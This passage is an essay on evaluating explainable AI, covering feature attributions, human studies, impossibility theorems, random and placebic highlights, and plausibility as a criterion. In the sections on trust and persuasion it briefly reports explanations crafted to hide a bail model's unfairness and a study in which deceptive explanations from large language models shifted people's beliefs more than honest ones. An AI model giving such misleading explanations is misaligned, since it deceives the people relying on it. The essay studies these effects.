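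But the comparison with sugar overstates how confident we can be in an untested explanation. Nobody needs to test the next spoonful of sugar, because people have dissolved so much of it and one spoonful is much like another. Readers vary far more, and the experts in Siu's study were no better at knowing when they were right. So an untested explanation may well be usable, but its designer usually has much weaker grounds for saying so.

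"Usable" is incomplete until we know the readers and the task, just as "soluble" is incomplete until we know the liquid. Sugar dissolves in water but hardly at all in oil. With enough time and training, somebody could probably find a use for almost any correct explanation, so a definition that requires only possible use, like Wilkenfeld's definition of an explanation, excludes very little unless it specifies the readers and the task. This looseness may make a testing requirement attractive, but specifying the readers and the task removes most of it.

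### A rule about claims

Suh and colleagues' requirement makes better sense as a rule about what developers may claim. It could say: do not claim that certain readers can use an explanation for a certain task unless you have evidence from similar people doing a similar task. Doshi-Velez and Kim had already proposed a general principle of this kind, that a claim should match the type of evaluation behind it. For the lender, the rule might work like this:

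| What the lender has done | What it may then claim, if the results are good |
|---|---|
| Checked that the scores add up to the gap | The scores account exactly for the difference from the average |
| Asked applicants what they thought of the letter | Applicants like the letter |
| Asked applicants what would have led to approval | Applicants can work out what would have led to approval |
| Sent the letter to some rejected applicants, chosen at random, and compared everyone's later applications | The letter helps applicants get loans |

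A lender that has designed its letters for applicants, but hasn't yet found out whether applicants can use them, can still send them and say exactly that. The rule doesn't imply that an untested system is unexplainable, since that claim would also lack evidence. Nor does it require a new experiment for a system if earlier experiments used similar readers, tasks and explanations.

Siu and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers in their own field stop claiming broadly that formal specifications are inherently human-interpretable, and say much more precisely what they are claiming and on what evidence. They add that a statistically significant result is not enough. Participants in Hurley's experiment, for instance, did significantly better than chance but were right only 65% of the time, which hardly anyone would accept from a safety inspector.

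Someone with a property-based definition can accept the rule too. If "explainable" means "supplies correct and brief scores", then mathematical checks are the right evidence for calling a system explainable, and the rule requires no other evidence. The developer would only have to make sure that customers don't take the word as a promise about what they will be able to do. The signal argument is therefore a good reason to adopt the rule, but it can't show which definition is right, because premise 3 assumes that "explainable" is about success with readers.

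### Two questions about explanations

In a list of misconceptions about explainable AI, Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, include the belief that every paper needs human studies. They have nothing against such studies, and call it reasonable and solid research to test whether explanations improve people's performance on the task they were made for. But they think that explaining something raises two separate questions:

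- What counts as an explanation of it?
- Which of its explanations are good ones for a particular person?

Researchers need properly designed studies with people to learn whether an explanation is good for a particular person. What counts as an explanation is a conceptual question, and Freiesleben and König hold that philosophers and mathematicians can study it using conceptual analysis and formal tools. In the loan case, whether −2 and −6 explain the score of −1 at all is a separate question from whether they are a good explanation to give a rejected applicant. A survey of applicants would help identify what they need, but it seems an odd way to find out whether Shapley values are explanations.

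Freiesleben and König accept that researchers could, in principle, skip the conceptual question and test things on people until something works. In practice, there is no limit to what could be presented as an explanation, so researchers need a theory of what they are looking for. Without one, they may run a careful experiment on something that was never worth testing. Freiesleben and König think many existing human studies would have benefited from more careful conceptual work beforehand.

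They also describe two situations in which formal evaluation is enough. One is when researchers have already run human studies on the same type of explanation. The other is when the purpose doesn't involve a reader's understanding. For example, someone who uses an explanation method to estimate a quantity can judge the method by its speed and accuracy.

The example of two lenders that send the same scores also supports their position. Arithmetic alone was enough to show that no applicant could learn from those scores whether 2 missed payments would have been few enough. Analysis can therefore refute a claim of usability before any testing with people, but it is much less able to establish one, because readers may be unable to find an answer that the explanation contains.

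Suh and colleagues could accept the distinction between the two questions but reply that "explainable", as developers use it, concerns the question about readers, since a hospital that asks for an explainable system wants its doctors to understand something. This reply isn't an objection to conceptual papers, or to papers that introduce a new method without testing it or claiming that people can use the results. Suh and colleagues already make an exception for some work on scientific discovery, where experts can check the findings directly, though they think such cases are a small minority.

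They could also appeal to Freiesleben and König's own view of purpose. The first misconception on the pair's list is that explanation methods need no purpose. Freiesleben and König say that a method should serve at least one, and they define a purpose as a goal people have in mind when they ask for an explanation. If a method's designers can't think of any situation in which it would help somebody, they should discard it. When the purpose is to help developers find faults in a model, Freiesleben and König want a study of whether the method helps them. Many purposes of explanation are of this kind, so in practice Freiesleben and König would ask for human studies quite often.

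The remaining disagreement is about when an argument can replace a test. Freiesleben and König want researchers to show that a method serves its purpose, "or at least clearly motivated", so a good enough argument would do. For explanations that advise people how to get a better decision, they would accept either an experiment or a careful justification of what such advice should be like. The work on temporal logic shows the risk of this, because it also rested on an argument, that the symbols have meanings and can be translated into English. Freiesleben and König could answer that this argument was never careful, since it ignored how hard it is to imagine every plan that a specification allows. They would probably be right, but that flaw was much easier to see after Siu's experiment.

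## Whether a correct explanation is enough

A developer can show that an explanation is correct without testing it on readers. If correctness is sufficient for explainability, showing this is enough to establish that the explanation qualifies, and tests with people can only identify which readers need more help.

The argument that a correct explanation is enough rests on the fact that its correctness doesn't depend on the reader. The scores −2 and −6 are the right SHAP values for the rejected loan applicant however the applicant reacts to them, and a programmer can check them without consulting anyone. Similarly, a railway timetable is still correct when a passenger reads the wrong column, and most people would say the mistake was the passenger's. A lender that sends out correct attributions could say that it has explained its decision and that any failure to understand is the applicant's.

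Haufe and colleagues provide much of the support for the claim that correctness is sufficient, though they do not make the claim themselves. They complain that many popular methods are defined only by their algorithms. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, never specified which inputs LIME ought to highlight, so whatever LIME highlights counts as important, and no result could show that it was wrong. Haufe and colleagues want developers to state formally what problem a method solves, so that its answers can be judged right or wrong. One team they cite added artificial lesions to real brain scans, so it knew which parts of each image a correct explanation should highlight and could check this without anyone having to read an explanation.

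When explanations fail to improve people's decisions, Haufe and colleagues see evidence of human biases, whereas Suh and colleagues would fault the explanations. The experimental result alone doesn't settle which interpretation is right.

### Suppressor variables

Haufe and colleagues' main example is a suppressor variable, an input that improves a model's predictions without being predictive on its own. Suppose a disease raises blood pressure and is equally common at every age, while healthy people's blood pressure also rises with age. A doctor can't predict whether a patient has the disease from age alone. But a model given both age and blood pressure can subtract the normal pressure for that age from the patient's and check whether any excess remains.

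Here is a version with numbers. Normal pressure is 100 plus half the patient's age, and the disease adds 20. The model calculates

output = pressure − 100 − age ÷ 2,

which gives 20 for everyone who is ill and 0 for everyone who is healthy. If half the patients are ill and their average age is 50, the average pressure is 135 and the average output is 10. Now take a healthy patient aged 70, whose pressure is also 135. The version of SHAP that ignores links between inputs gives a score of 1 × (135 − 135) = 0 for blood pressure and −½ × (70 − 50) = −10 for age.

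The scores therefore attribute the healthy result entirely to age. A reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that being 70 protects people from the disease. Yet the scores describe the model's arithmetic accurately, and they would pass a standard test of faithfulness. Replacing the patient's age with the average changes the output from 0 to 10, halfway between healthy and ill, while replacing the blood pressure with the average changes nothing. Haufe and colleagues point out that such tests share the limitations of the methods they assess, because neither properly accounts for how the inputs are related. SHAP, LIME and several other popular methods give scores to suppressors.

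If "correct" means faithful to the model, the −10 is correct and the reader has misunderstood it. Under Haufe and colleagues' stricter requirement, that only inputs linked to the real-world outcome should receive a score, the −10 is incorrect. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) presents its formal requirement as a minimal assumption that people typically make when given an explanation. It warns that a doctor who sees a high score for something unrelated to the disease may wrongly decide that the model is untrustworthy.

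So the stricter requirement comes from an idea about what readers will infer. Researchers can check whether an explanation meets it without involving readers, but they chose to check it because of readers. The requirement also doesn't suit everyone. A developer deciding which inputs to remove needs to know that the model uses age, and a score of zero would encourage the developer to delete it. Haufe and colleagues accept this, saying that doctors, regulators and developers need different information and that no single explanation can serve them all.

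### An experiment with four levels of correctness

Baer and colleagues tested whether more correct explanations help people predict an AI's output. They generated curves 200 points long and added a peak or a valley, 30 points wide, at a random place in each. A simulated AI put curves with an added peak in Class A and those with an added valley in Class B. The rest of each curve varied randomly and had bumps of about the same size, so it was hard to see by eye which bump mattered. A heatmap that looked like a feature attribution highlighted the bump that mattered. It didn't show whether the curve rose or fell there, so people still had to look at the curve.

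Because the researchers had invented the AI, they knew the correct explanation exactly. To make it less correct, they slid the highlighted region sideways until it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the added bump, while keeping the heatmap's general appearance the same. They randomly assigned 200 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree, to see either the correct heatmaps or one of the three altered versions. Each person predicted the AI's answer for 20 training curves, with feedback after each, and then for 20 test curves without feedback. Finally, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used.

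| Correctness of the heatmap | Participants | Average accuracy on the test curves | Standard deviation (percentage points) | Described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 |

Accuracy was 14.6 percentage points lower at 70% correctness than at 100% (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 22.2). The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, because the data were consistent with anything from a fall of 14.8 points to a rise of 1.7. Accuracy did not fall significantly between 70% and 55%, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a fall of 10 points or more. They think this suggests a threshold between 70% and 100%. But people who are right 54% of the time are already close to the 50% expected from guessing, so accuracy had little room to fall further.

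Correctness evidently mattered, but it was not enough for everyone. The 51 people with fully correct heatmaps averaged 69%, but they fell into two groups. Of the 51, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, while many of the others stayed near chance. The random wandering may have hidden the added bump in a few curves, so perfect accuracy may have been impossible, but this can't explain why some people did so much worse than others with equally correct heatmaps.

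Even the people who predicted well did not always know why they were right. Of those 23, 12 described the right pattern, 9 described a wrong one, and 2 reported no pattern. Wrong answers across the study included the curve's overall trend and the position of the highlighting. Baer and colleagues warn that an abstract pattern is hard to describe in a few sentences, so some of the nine may have understood more than they wrote. People's ratings of their own understanding were also unreliable. At 70% correctness, 40% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although nobody at that level got more than 15 of the 20 test curves right.

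Someone who thinks a correct explanation is enough could point to some limits in the study's design. Half the participants finished in about 12 minutes or less, and the researchers couldn't verify how hard they tried. The task also removed the background knowledge that a doctor or a loan officer would use to interpret a real explanation. The researchers added some random noise even to the 100% heatmaps for realism, so "fully correct" describes where the highlighted region was centred, not every colour in it. Because every participant received a heatmap, the study can't show whether the displaced ones misled people or just failed to inform them.

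The heatmap was also correct but incomplete. A sentence such as "the AI checks whether there is a peak or a valley in the highlighted part" would have been just as correct, and it would probably have helped many of the people who failed. When asked for the pattern, 23 participants across the four groups described only the heatmap, as if the AI had classified the colours themselves. If that is why people failed, they needed a fuller explanation, and a more accurate heatmap would not have helped.

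### Comparisons between real methods

Earlier researchers gave existing attribution methods formal scores and mostly found that the methods with better scores did not help people more. But these methods differ in many ways besides correctness, so the results are much harder to interpret than Baer's.

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of marking the parts of a photograph that influenced an image classifier. Grad-CAM colours whole regions from cold to warm, Guided Backpropagation mostly traces edges, and LIME cuts out separate patches. The researchers analysed data from 166 graduates in information and communication technology, each of whom saw one kind of map. For 12 object classes, participants estimated how often the classifier was right and predicted which of six further images it would classify correctly.

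| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimating the classifier's accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single images | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Monotonicity (higher is better) | 0.734 | 0.830 | 0.486 |

The last three rows are measures of correctness. Deletion removes the highest-scoring pixels first and tracks how far the classifier's confidence falls. Insertion adds them back to a blurred image. Monotonicity checks whether higher-scoring pixels raise the confidence more. Guided Backpropagation did best on two of these three measures and on four of the study's seven, but people did best with Grad-CAM. Their trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the methods.

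People may simply find coloured regions easier to read than traced edges, so this result may not be evidence that correctness is unhelpful. Grad-CAM could win on readability despite being less correct, even if the more correct of two similar-looking maps would help people more. As Baer and colleagues point out, the methods in such studies also differ in how complicated their maps are and how much of the image they highlight. It is also uncertain which of Kares's methods was the most correct, because insertion favoured Grad-CAM and the other two measures did not.

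Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, compared six feature attribution methods in experiments with 1,150 people. Participants studied images along with the model's predictions, and most also saw heatmaps. They then predicted the model's answers for new images without heatmaps, which required them to have learned something general about the model. In one task, a model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. After the last of three training sessions, people who had trained with Grad-CAM were right 84% of the time, compared with 63% for people who had trained without heatmaps. Some methods also helped people predict how a model classified leaves from two plant families, but the improvement was smaller. No method helped people predict the answers of a model that often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

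Deletion scores did not predict which methods would help, and in the two tasks where methods did help, some of the least useful had the best scores. Colin and colleagues suspect that heatmaps fall short because they show where the evidence is but not what it is. Location is nearly the whole answer when a model relies on snow, but when it relies on a fox's ear, readers still don't know whether the ear's shape, size or colour matters. Consistent with this, heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked more alike. This is only a correlation across six methods and three tasks, but it fits Baer's experiment, where people also learned the location of the evidence but not the pattern.

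Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 laypeople to judge whether an image classifier's label was right, with heatmaps to help them. The heatmaps' formal scores, which measured how well each heatmap matched a box that people had drawn around the object, correlated only weakly with how well participants did (0.22 at most). A heatmap that correctly showed that a cancer model relied on the hospital's name would get a very low score on such a measure, so the study provides little evidence about whether an explanation that is faithful to the model helps people.

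Its most informative comparison may be with a program that highlights the most noticeable object in a picture without using the classifier. On the ImageNet photographs, people with these heatmaps were right 72.1% of the time, compared with 72.6% for Grad-CAM and 72.4% for people who saw only the classifier's confidence. People can recognise most everyday objects for themselves, so they may have had little need for a correct account of the classifier. Baer and colleagues used meaningless curves to avoid this problem.

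*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) removed the differences in appearance by showing eight variants of Shapley values in the same bar chart. In 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, no variant made decisions more accurate than they were without an explanation, although explanations did make people more confident. Formal scores such as faithfulness did not reliably predict how clear people found an explanation or how much it helped. This is better evidence than comparing heatmaps that look nothing alike, and some participants were doing the kind of work they do professionally. But the variants define an absent input differently, so in a sense they measure slightly different things. The study therefore varied more than correctness, and only Baer's experiment varied correctness alone.

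### When the answer isn't in the explanation

In all these experiments, a better reader might have done better. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for some questions no reader could. Their theorems cover attribution methods with two properties:

- **Completeness** is what Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy: the scores add up to the gap between the output and its average.
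- **Linearity** means that if a model just adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function.

SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, another popular method.

Three lenders who look only at income show how the problem arises. Incomes of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are equally common, and each lender scores them as follows:

| Income | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average score |
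|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Lender B | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Lender C | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

An applicant with an income of 4 scores 4 with every lender, one more than the average. Since income is the only input, its attribution must be +1 in all three cases to satisfy completeness. An income of 5 would raise the applicant's score with Lender A, make no difference with Lender B, and lower it with Lender C, which perhaps specialises in customers on modest incomes. The applicant cannot tell from the +1 which of these would happen.

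In the earlier example, two lenders sent the same scores of −2 and −6. An applicant could have worked out the answer if they also knew each lender's average number of missed payments and that the rules were linear. Here the average income and the average score are the same for all three lenders, so knowing them doesn't help.

The reverse can also happen. If Lender A gave applicants with an income of 1 a score of −4 instead of 1, the average would fall to 2 and our applicant's attribution would rise to +2, though nothing would change for anyone with an income near 4. The attribution depends on how the lender treats people quite unlike the applicant, which is irrelevant to what the applicant wants to know.

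Bilodeau and colleagues' main theorem says that this can happen with any complete and linear method, provided the model could be flexible enough, as most neural networks are. Imagine a reader who must decide from the attribution alone whether a slightly higher income raises or lowers the score. Let s be the reader's chance of being right about the rising model they handle worst, and t the same for falling models. Then

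s + t ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin achieves ½ + ½ = 1, and always answering "raises" achieves 1 + 0 = 1, so in this worst-case sense the attribution is no better than guessing. The proof works much like the table:

1. Take a model in which the score rises near the applicant's income, and choose any attribution, such as +1.
2. Leave the model alone near that income, but change its scores for other incomes until the average is exactly 1 below the applicant's score. Completeness then makes the attribution +1.
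3. Do the same with a model in which the score falls near the applicant's income.
4. A reader who sees only the +1 must treat both models alike. If the reader answers "raises" with probability p, the chance of being right is p for one model and 1 − p for the other, and these add up to 1.

Linearity extends the argument to models with more inputs. But the argument may not hold for a reader with extra knowledge. Someone who knew that the lender's rule was a straight line could reason that an income 1 above the average had added 1 point, so another 1 would add another point. For linear models, attributions usually do answer such questions.

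The theorem also concerns the worst case, so attributions might still work for most models that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten neural networks on each. They used attributions to infer whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME and simpler methods that look only at small changes did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but about as well as guessing on the images.

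An applicant who can't answer the question from +1 has not misunderstood anything, because even the best possible reader would fail. More training or a clearer bar chart wouldn't help, and +1 is already the exact attribution, so a more accurate calculation wouldn't help either. In Baer's study, by contrast, the successful participants showed that the fully correct heatmaps and the feedback contained enough information to predict the AI, so it makes sense to ask what went wrong with the others.

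The lender can fix this by running its program again with an income of 5 and reporting the result. A letter saying "with an income of 5, you would have scored 3" is no more correct than one saying "+1", but it answers the question. Bilodeau and colleagues show that this approach works more generally, although it can be slow. They calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would be enough to detect a model's sensitivity to ten pixels containing a watermark at least 90% of the time, with no false alarms, assuming a limit on how sharply the model's output can change.

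Other proofs show that attributions can fail when inputs are correlated. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) finds that they fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, and proposes scoring inputs in groups. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete (ranking every pair) at once. Suppose income and savings carry almost the same information, and two equally accurate models rely mainly on different ones. A faithful ranking puts income first for one model and savings first for the other, so it isn't stable. A stable ranking has to be wrong about one of the models or leave the two inputs unranked. Anyone who defines explainability by a list of desirable properties therefore has to check that a single explanation can have them all.

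### What a defender can still say

If "explainable" is defined as "comes with correct explanations", then a correct explanation is enough, and none of these results, including Baer's, can refute that. They do refute the claim that a correct explanation ensures that its readers can predict the model, state its rule or answer what-if questions. People usually want explainable systems because they expect some such benefit, so this definition leaves out most of what makes explainability interesting.

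In Baer's experiment, 28 of the 51 people with fully correct heatmaps got fewer than 16 answers right. The defender could again blame the readers, which is fair when one person misreads an explanation, but when more than half do, we would start to suspect the explanation. The defender can fairly object that these were strangers spending a few minutes on meaningless curves, and that specialists who cared about the answer might do much better. The fraud analysts give us reason not to assume so, and the defender would have to test specialists to support the claim. Blaming readers also doesn't answer Bilodeau's theorem.

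A better reply is that correctness depends on the question, as in van Fraassen's account of explanation. The +1 correctly answers a question about the average, but not the applicant's question about a higher income. Haufe and colleagues come close to this view when they say that there can be several kinds of explanation correctness, depending on what information people ask for. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, similarly complain that researchers have not agreed on what saliency maps are for or which of their users' questions they address. A defender who requires a correct answer to the reader's own question can deal with both the suppressor variable and the three lenders. The −10 for age correctly answers a developer who asks what the model uses, but not a doctor who asks what is linked to the disease.

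This version of the claim is much more plausible, and it still differs from a use-based definition because the reader does not have to succeed in using the explanation. It also gives developers a standard they can meet by themselves. A lender can guarantee that its answer is right and relevant, but not that every applicant will follow it. However, correctness now depends partly on readers, since somebody has to find out what they are asking.

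The revised claim still has counterexamples, because a correct and relevant answer can be too hard to use. A full record of a neural network's calculations is too long to follow, and people often misjudged the temporal-logic specifications even though they were exact. A defender who also requires the answer to be simple faces two problems. The specifications were already fairly short, and nobody can decide how simple is simple enough without knowing something about the answer's readers.

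## Whether a useful explanation is enough

Under the simplest use-based definition, a system is explainable if its explanations help readers with a task, even if those explanations are false about the model. But explanations can help for reasons unrelated to the information they give about the model.

### Random highlights that helped

*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) reports the hotel-review experiment that Bansal and colleagues discussed, in which people tried to spot fakes. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid online workers wrote the fakes. A simple linear model classified 87% of the test reviews correctly. Nine groups of 80 people judged 20 reviews each, with different kinds of help. One group saw the model's prediction and a heatmap that shaded the ten words with the largest weights in the model. The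 heatmap is a feature attribution, though it didn't show whether a word counted for or against the review. Another group saw the prediction and a heatmap of randomly chosen words.

Guo and colleagues later calculated each display's behavioural value, the change in decision performance that the explanation caused. Real heatmaps raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13) and random ones by 7 (3 to 10), so the random highlights produced about 70% of the benefit of the real ones. Guo and colleagues' main text attributes the real heatmaps to LIME, but Lai and Tan took them directly from the model's weights, so an inaccurate approximation of the model can't explain why the real heatmaps did so little better.

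| What people saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 51.1% |
| The model's verdict | 61.9% |
| The verdict and random highlights | about 69% |
| The verdict and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The verdict and the real heatmap | 72.5% |
| The verdict and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

(The figure for random highlights is 61.9% plus Guo and colleagues' 7 points.)

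The gains are relative to a group that saw only the verdict. Those people did not know how good the model was, so almost anything that made it look competent could help them. In the sentiment experiments by Bansal and colleagues, the comparison group saw the model's confidence, and explanations added almost nothing.

The two confidence intervals overlap between 0.07 and 0.10, but this is a poor test of whether the displays were equally useful, because both gains use the same comparison group. Lai and Tan found that people followed the model's prediction significantly more often with real heatmaps (78.7%) than with random ones (73.4%). The content of the real heatmaps probably made some difference, though a fairly small one.

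### How highlighting can help without informing anyone

Suppose people follow the model on a share f of the reviews, without any sense of when it is wrong. There are only two possible answers, so they are right whenever they follow a correct verdict or reject an incorrect one:

accuracy = 0.87f + 0.13(1 − f) = 0.13 + 0.74f

Following the model 73.4% of the time without looking at which words it had highlighted would give an accuracy of 67.3%, and following it 78.7% of the time would give 71.2%. People's actual accuracy was only slightly higher, at about 69% and 72.5%.

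This fits Bansal and colleagues' observation that explanations had helped only where the model was better than the people. If the model had been right only half the time, the 0.74 in the formula would have been zero, and people would have gained nothing by following the model more often. If the model had usually been wrong, the same highlights would have done harm.

Lai and Tan found something similar with a false statement about accuracy. They told one group that the model was right about 50% of the time, which should have discouraged people from relying on it. That group still followed the model more often, and was significantly better at judging the reviews, than people who were told nothing about its accuracy. The advantage was no longer significant when the statement added that the model was "correct 5 out of 10 times".

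People may also have learned something from the real heatmaps. They did slightly but significantly better with heatmaps and no verdict than with the review alone, and the verdict can't explain that improvement. One participant noticed that the fake review in the training examples had the most highlighted uses of "my" and "I". But no group saw random highlights without the verdict, so highlighting any ten words may make people read more carefully.

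If a definition required only a positive behavioural value, the random highlights would make the hotel-review model explainable. This is hard to accept, because someone could repeat the experiment with new random words each day, and every set would count as a different "explanation" of the same verdict.

### Trust in empty and misleading explanations

Eiband and colleagues tested "placebic" explanations, which have the form of a reason but give no relevant information. For example, a lender might write, "We rejected your application because our model assessed it as one to reject." According to *Explanations considered harmful* (Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, 2024), the placebic explanations produced about as much trust as real ones.

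Misleading explanations can also produce trust. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave 47 law students explanations that hid the unfairness of a model for bail decisions. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, call this manipulation because the students came to trust the unfair model more. They also cite the work as evidence that explanations can all score high on truthfulness but differ in how fair they make the model look. A developer could therefore choose the most flattering explanation, and it would still score high on truthfulness.

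These two experiments are weaker counterexamples than the random highlights, because both measured trust. A law student who trusts an unfair bail model hasn't used the explanation just by trusting the model, and may make worse decisions because of it. The experiments count against a use-based definition only if it treats trust as a use. They are a good reason not to test explanations by asking people whether they trust the system.

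An explanation that persuades people isn't necessarily useful to them either. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. But plausible false explanations don't always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had people guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Some saw "bogus" explanations of the AI's predictions, which were plausible but unfaithful to the model. These people were less likely to follow the AI than those who saw no explanation, and participants tended to prefer their own intuitions.

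### When wrong explanations did harm

In other experiments, wrong explanations made people perform worse. If this usually happens, a use-based definition would exclude most wrong explanations without mentioning correctness.

In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison and colleagues (2023) asked 136 people to identify 12 birds from photographs. Each person answered, saw the AI's answer with an explanation, and then answered again. For some participants the explanation was a description of the bird, and for others it was the three most similar pictures from the training data. The researchers chose the birds so that the AI was right about half of them, and so that half of its explanations were wrong both when it was right and when it was wrong. A description counted as wrong if it didn't fit the species the AI had named, and the pictures counted as wrong if at least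 two of them showed some other species.

| Accuracy of the 53 non-experts with the AI's help | Correct explanations | Wrong explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 48.8% | 42.9% |
| Similar pictures | 49.3% | 36.7% |

The 83 experts sometimes did better with wrong pictures. When they started with the right answer and the AI then gave a wrong one, they kept their answer 57% of the time with wrong pictures, but only 29% with correct ones. The correct pictures all showed the species that the AI had mistakenly named, so they consistently supported the mistake. The wrong pictures often revealed it, because in 60% of these cases they were consistent with the bird actually in the photograph.

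The experiment tested whether explanations agreed with the AI's answer, not whether they reflected its reasoning, so a "wrong" explanation could still be faithful to the model. The researchers found the similar pictures by comparing image features that came with the AI model. If the nearest matches to a warbler were three other species, showing them may have accurately shown which pictures the model represented as similar.

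Cabitza and colleagues gave 19 logic puzzles to 22 master's students in artificial intelligence, with answers and explanations from a simulated chatbot. The chatbot answered 13 puzzles correctly, but its explanations for 6 of these were misleading. In one puzzle it correctly picked out the word "flowers", but its explanation was that the remaining words were colours, when they were all names of flowers. The students did significantly worse on puzzles with misleading explanations than on those with good ones, and the difference was largest among the weakest students. Their confidence didn't differ significantly, so they may not have noticed that anything was wrong. But the two kinds of explanation came with different puzzles, which could account for some of the gap.

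The harm can also outlast the AI's help. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, asked 160 people to classify buildings by architectural style. Participants had no AI help, AI advice alone, advice with correct explanations, or advice with incorrect explanations. Incorrect explanations of correct advice lowered performance while people had the AI's help. They also made people worse at the task when they later worked alone, because they had learned the wrong way to recognise a style.

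These results are compatible with those from the hotel reviews. Morrison's and Cabitza's experiments compared wrong explanations with correct ones, but not with AI advice that had no explanation. A wrong explanation can be worse than a correct one and still be better than none, as the random highlights were. The explanations also failed in different ways, since a false claim about architecture gives people a bad reason that they may use again, while a few shaded words in a hotel review give them almost nothing to get wrong.

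Baer and colleagues note that the three harm studies measured how well people did with an AI, not whether they understood it. A student who rejects a chatbot's right answer because the reason given is silly has lost trust in the advice, but may not have formed any false belief about how the chatbot works. So these studies show that false explanations can be harmful, but they provide little evidence about explanations that are wrong only about how the model works.

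### The argument against plausibility

Developers often choose explanation methods that produce plausible results. Jin and colleagues cite the survey by Nauta and colleagues, in which 68 of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation measured plausibility, more than measured anything else. The usual measure is the overlap between what the explanation highlights and what a person would highlight. Jin and colleagues think this is a mistake, even when the explanations are reasonably truthful about the model. A central part of their argument goes like this:

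1. People are more likely to accept an AI's answer if its explanation looks plausible.
2. Explanation methods don't generally ensure that right answers get more plausible explanations than wrong ones.
3. So if developers make all explanations more plausible, people will accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones.
4. People who accept right and wrong answers equally often cannot do better than both the AI alone and themselves alone.

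Step 4 is the point of their first theorem. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and a doctor is right 70% of the time no matter how hard the case is for the AI. The doctor either accepts the AI's answer or judges the case alone.

| Right answers the doctor accepts | Wrong answers the doctor accepts | Accuracy of doctor and AI together |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 70% |
| 75% | 75% | 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 70% = 77.5% |
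| All | All | 80% |
| 95% | 40% | 87.2% |

In the first three rows, the result is an average of 70% and 80%, so it cannot exceed 80%. In the last row, the doctor accepts 76 right answers out of every 100 cases, judges 16 cases alone, and gets about 11 of those right. To beat the AI, the doctor has to accept right answers more often than wrong ones. Jin and colleagues conclude that plausibility helps only if it correlates with the AI being right.

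The hotel review results fit this well. Lai and Tan's figures imply that people shown real heatmaps followed the model about 79% of the time when it was right and 74% of the time when it was wrong. Their accuracy was 72.5%, far below the 87% they would have reached by always following the model.

The evidence for the first two steps is less secure. For step 1, Jin and colleagues use data from 35 neurosurgeons who each graded tumours on 25 brain scans with an AI's help and rated how closely its heatmaps matched their own clinical judgement. Surgeons may find a heatmap more plausible because they already agree with the AI, so the ratings could be an effect of agreement as well as a cause. For step 2, in earlier work they found no significant difference in plausibility between right and wrong predictions in two medical tasks. But they also report correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4 between plausibility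 and the quality of the AI's decisions in a tumour-grading task, where using plausibility as a guide would have given a surgeon some help in spotting mistakes.

Jin and colleagues also argue that an explanation can be easy to understand without being plausible. Their example is a model that recognises a bee by the flower it is sitting on. A heatmap highlighting the flower may confuse people. Adding a line of text to explain that the model relied on the flower makes the explanation clear, although nobody would accept this as a good way to identify a bee. A developer who selected explanations for plausibility would discard this one.

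### Explaining a decision and justifying it

This example depends on the difference between explaining a model's decision and justifying it. Explaining the decision means showing why the model made it, while justifying it means giving people a reason to accept it. "There's a flower in the picture" explains why the model labeled the picture "bee" but is a poor reason to believe the label.

Jin and colleagues compare an explanation method to a telescope or an MRI scanner, which is meant to show what is there. In their view, the method should therefore be judged against the model's own decision process rather than the reasons a person would have given. They think people confuse these two standards because, in ordinary conversation, a good reason for a conclusion is usually a sign that the conclusion is true.

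The opposite case is a justification that doesn't explain. Suppose a lender's model rejects people because of their postcode, and the lender writes to a rejected applicant, "You have missed 3 payments." This is true and a sensible reason to refuse a loan, but it isn't why the model rejected this applicant. If the applicant gets down to 1 missed payment and applies again from the same address, the model will reject them again.

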